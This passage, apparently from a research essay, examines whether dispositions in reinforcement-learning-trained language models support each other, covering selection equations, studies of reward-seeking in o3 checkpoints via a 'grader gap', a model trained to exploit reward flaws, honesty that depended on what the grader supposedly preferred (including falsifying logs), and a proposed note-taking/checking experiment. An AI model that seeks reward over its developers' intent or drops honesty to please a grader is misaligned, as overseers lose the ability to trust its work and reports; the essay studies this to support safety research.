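Δp_B = α·p_B(1 − p_B)(r_B + κ·p_A).

The more common trait A is, the faster B spreads. With α = 0.1, p_B = 0.5, r_B = 0.2 and κ = 0.6, trait B gains 1.7 percentage points per step when 80% of responses have trait A, but only 0.65 points when 10% do. The Price equation would be exactly right in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the support. An experimenter has to make A rarer, keep everything else the same, and see whether B's gain per step falls, which Soubki and colleagues did not do.

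In the same example, B can also increase through hitchhiking. If the two traits tend to occur in the same responses, reward for A raises B by α·r_A·Cov(a, b) even when κ is zero. This contribution disappears if the experimenter chooses tasks in which the traits are uncorrelated, but the bonus for having both remains.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses a similar question on a larger scale. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who also include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

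That prediction requires only selection for a single, widely useful trait. A strategy that earns reward in every environment is reinforced in all of them, while a specialised one is reinforced only where it applies. Measuring the selection pressures on two traits could reveal mutual support only if the experimenter also varied how common one trait was and checked whether the pressure on the other changed.

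*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion about varied training using a simple mathematical model. Reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still come to dominate if the training is varied enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line. This matters for the search for a critical mass because, in this model, whether a trait comes to dominate depends on its starting level even though no other trait supports it.

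### One disposition beneath many behaviours

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tracked reward-seeking itself in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, meaning whatever scores the model's work, preferred one style of code and the model's developer preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference between the copies in how often they use a given style. If the copy taught that the grader prefers a style uses it in 90% of programs, and the other copy uses it in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points.

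The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a single reinforcement learning run. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while preferences among other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat. As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. In one comparison, its average gap was 86 points, versus 33 for the same model without that training.

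These data cover one disposition at a time, and selection by reward can explain its growth. In another experiment, more relevant to linked traits, the documents described a grader that rewarded either honesty or finishing the task at any cost, while the developer wanted the opposite. When the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a log, its honesty depended much more on the grader's supposed preference late in training than early on.

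Honesty in the late version therefore depended partly on reward-seeking. Many other good behaviours might depend on it in the same way. Reward-seeking would then be a shared cause, and the behaviours would all fail together if the model came to expect the grader to reward something else. The support would be mutual only if honesty also helped maintain reward-seeking, which the experiment did not test.

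Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking. This suggests that the increase depends on the model or on how its developers trained it, though a single replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

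### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment needs two traits whose dependence on each other the experimenter can switch on and off, such as note-taking and checking. A small language model could solve long arithmetic problems, with the option to write intermediate results in a notes field and call a checking tool before it answers. It would receive a reward for a correct answer and a small penalty for each note and each check.

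In the linked version of the task, the tool compares the answer with the notes, so checking is useless without notes, and taking notes is wasted effort unless the model then checks. In the unlinked version, the tool checks the answer using the original problem, and the model earns a separate small reward for taking notes. The experimenter would adjust the rewards so that each trait initially earned the same average amount in both versions. Other models would learn only one of the traits, with the same reward for it.

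All the models would then get the same further training, with an extra penalty for each use of either trait as the drift. The original task has to continue during this training because this kind of support works through reward. If the models trained only on unrelated text, a linked pair might fade as fast as an unlinked one even though the support was real. The main measurement would be the number of updates before each trait fell to half its starting frequency. If support matters, the linked pair should last longer than the unlinked pair and longer than either trait alone.

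The removal test comes next, and it is worth doing in two ways. In one group, the experimenter would delete the notes before the tool could use them, which takes away their benefit without training the model against taking them. In another group, the experimenter would train note-taking away with a heavy penalty for notes alone, then remove that penalty and give the model the same further training as the rest. The explanations predict different results for checking:

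| What connects the traits | If the notes are deleted | If note-taking is trained away |
|---|---|---|
| Support through reward | Checking fades faster | Checking fades faster |
| A shared internal cause | Checking fades at the usual rate | Checking weakens at once |
| Nothing, because reward maintains each separately | Checking fades at the usual rate | Checking fades at the usual rate |

More than one of these explanations could be true. If checking weakened more when note-taking was trained away than when the notes were deleted, a shared cause would probably explain much of the extra loss. Disabling the tool and measuring how fast note-taking faded would then show whether the two dispositions supported each other.

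To look for a critical mass, the experimenter would vary how common each of the two traits is at the start, for instance 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of responses. This gives 25 combinations, or 125 runs if each is repeated five times. If each run were as large as Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic runs, the experiment would take about 1.6 million training responses, which is modest by current standards.

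In a coalition, a strong partner can keep a weak one from dying out. Finding only that weak pairs die out and strong pairs survive would not show this, because a lone trait can have a threshold too. For example, checking that starts at 5% might disappear when notes also start at 5%, but recover when notes start at 40%. In the unlinked version, the starting level of notes should make no difference to whether checking survives.

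Chance could produce a false threshold. With 128 responses per update, a trait that occurs in 0.5% of responses is missing from about half of the updates, so training often has nothing to reinforce. With 1,280 responses, it is missing from fewer than one update in 500. Larger batches should therefore lower a threshold that is due to chance but leave a real critical mass in roughly the same place.

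The experimenter would also need problems where the penalty never applied. If note-taking persisted on those problems, the further training would have suppressed it elsewhere without removing it.

A negative result would count heavily against the idea, because the linked task strongly favors mutual support. A positive result would show that two dispositions in a neural network can maintain each other when a task links them, but not that this happens among traits nobody has deliberately linked. Truthfulness and openness to correction, which rose together in OpenAI's experiment, would be good candidates for testing this. Researchers could weaken one trait in half of the model's copies, apply the same harmful fine-tuning to every copy, and see whether the other trait declined sooner where the first had been weakened.
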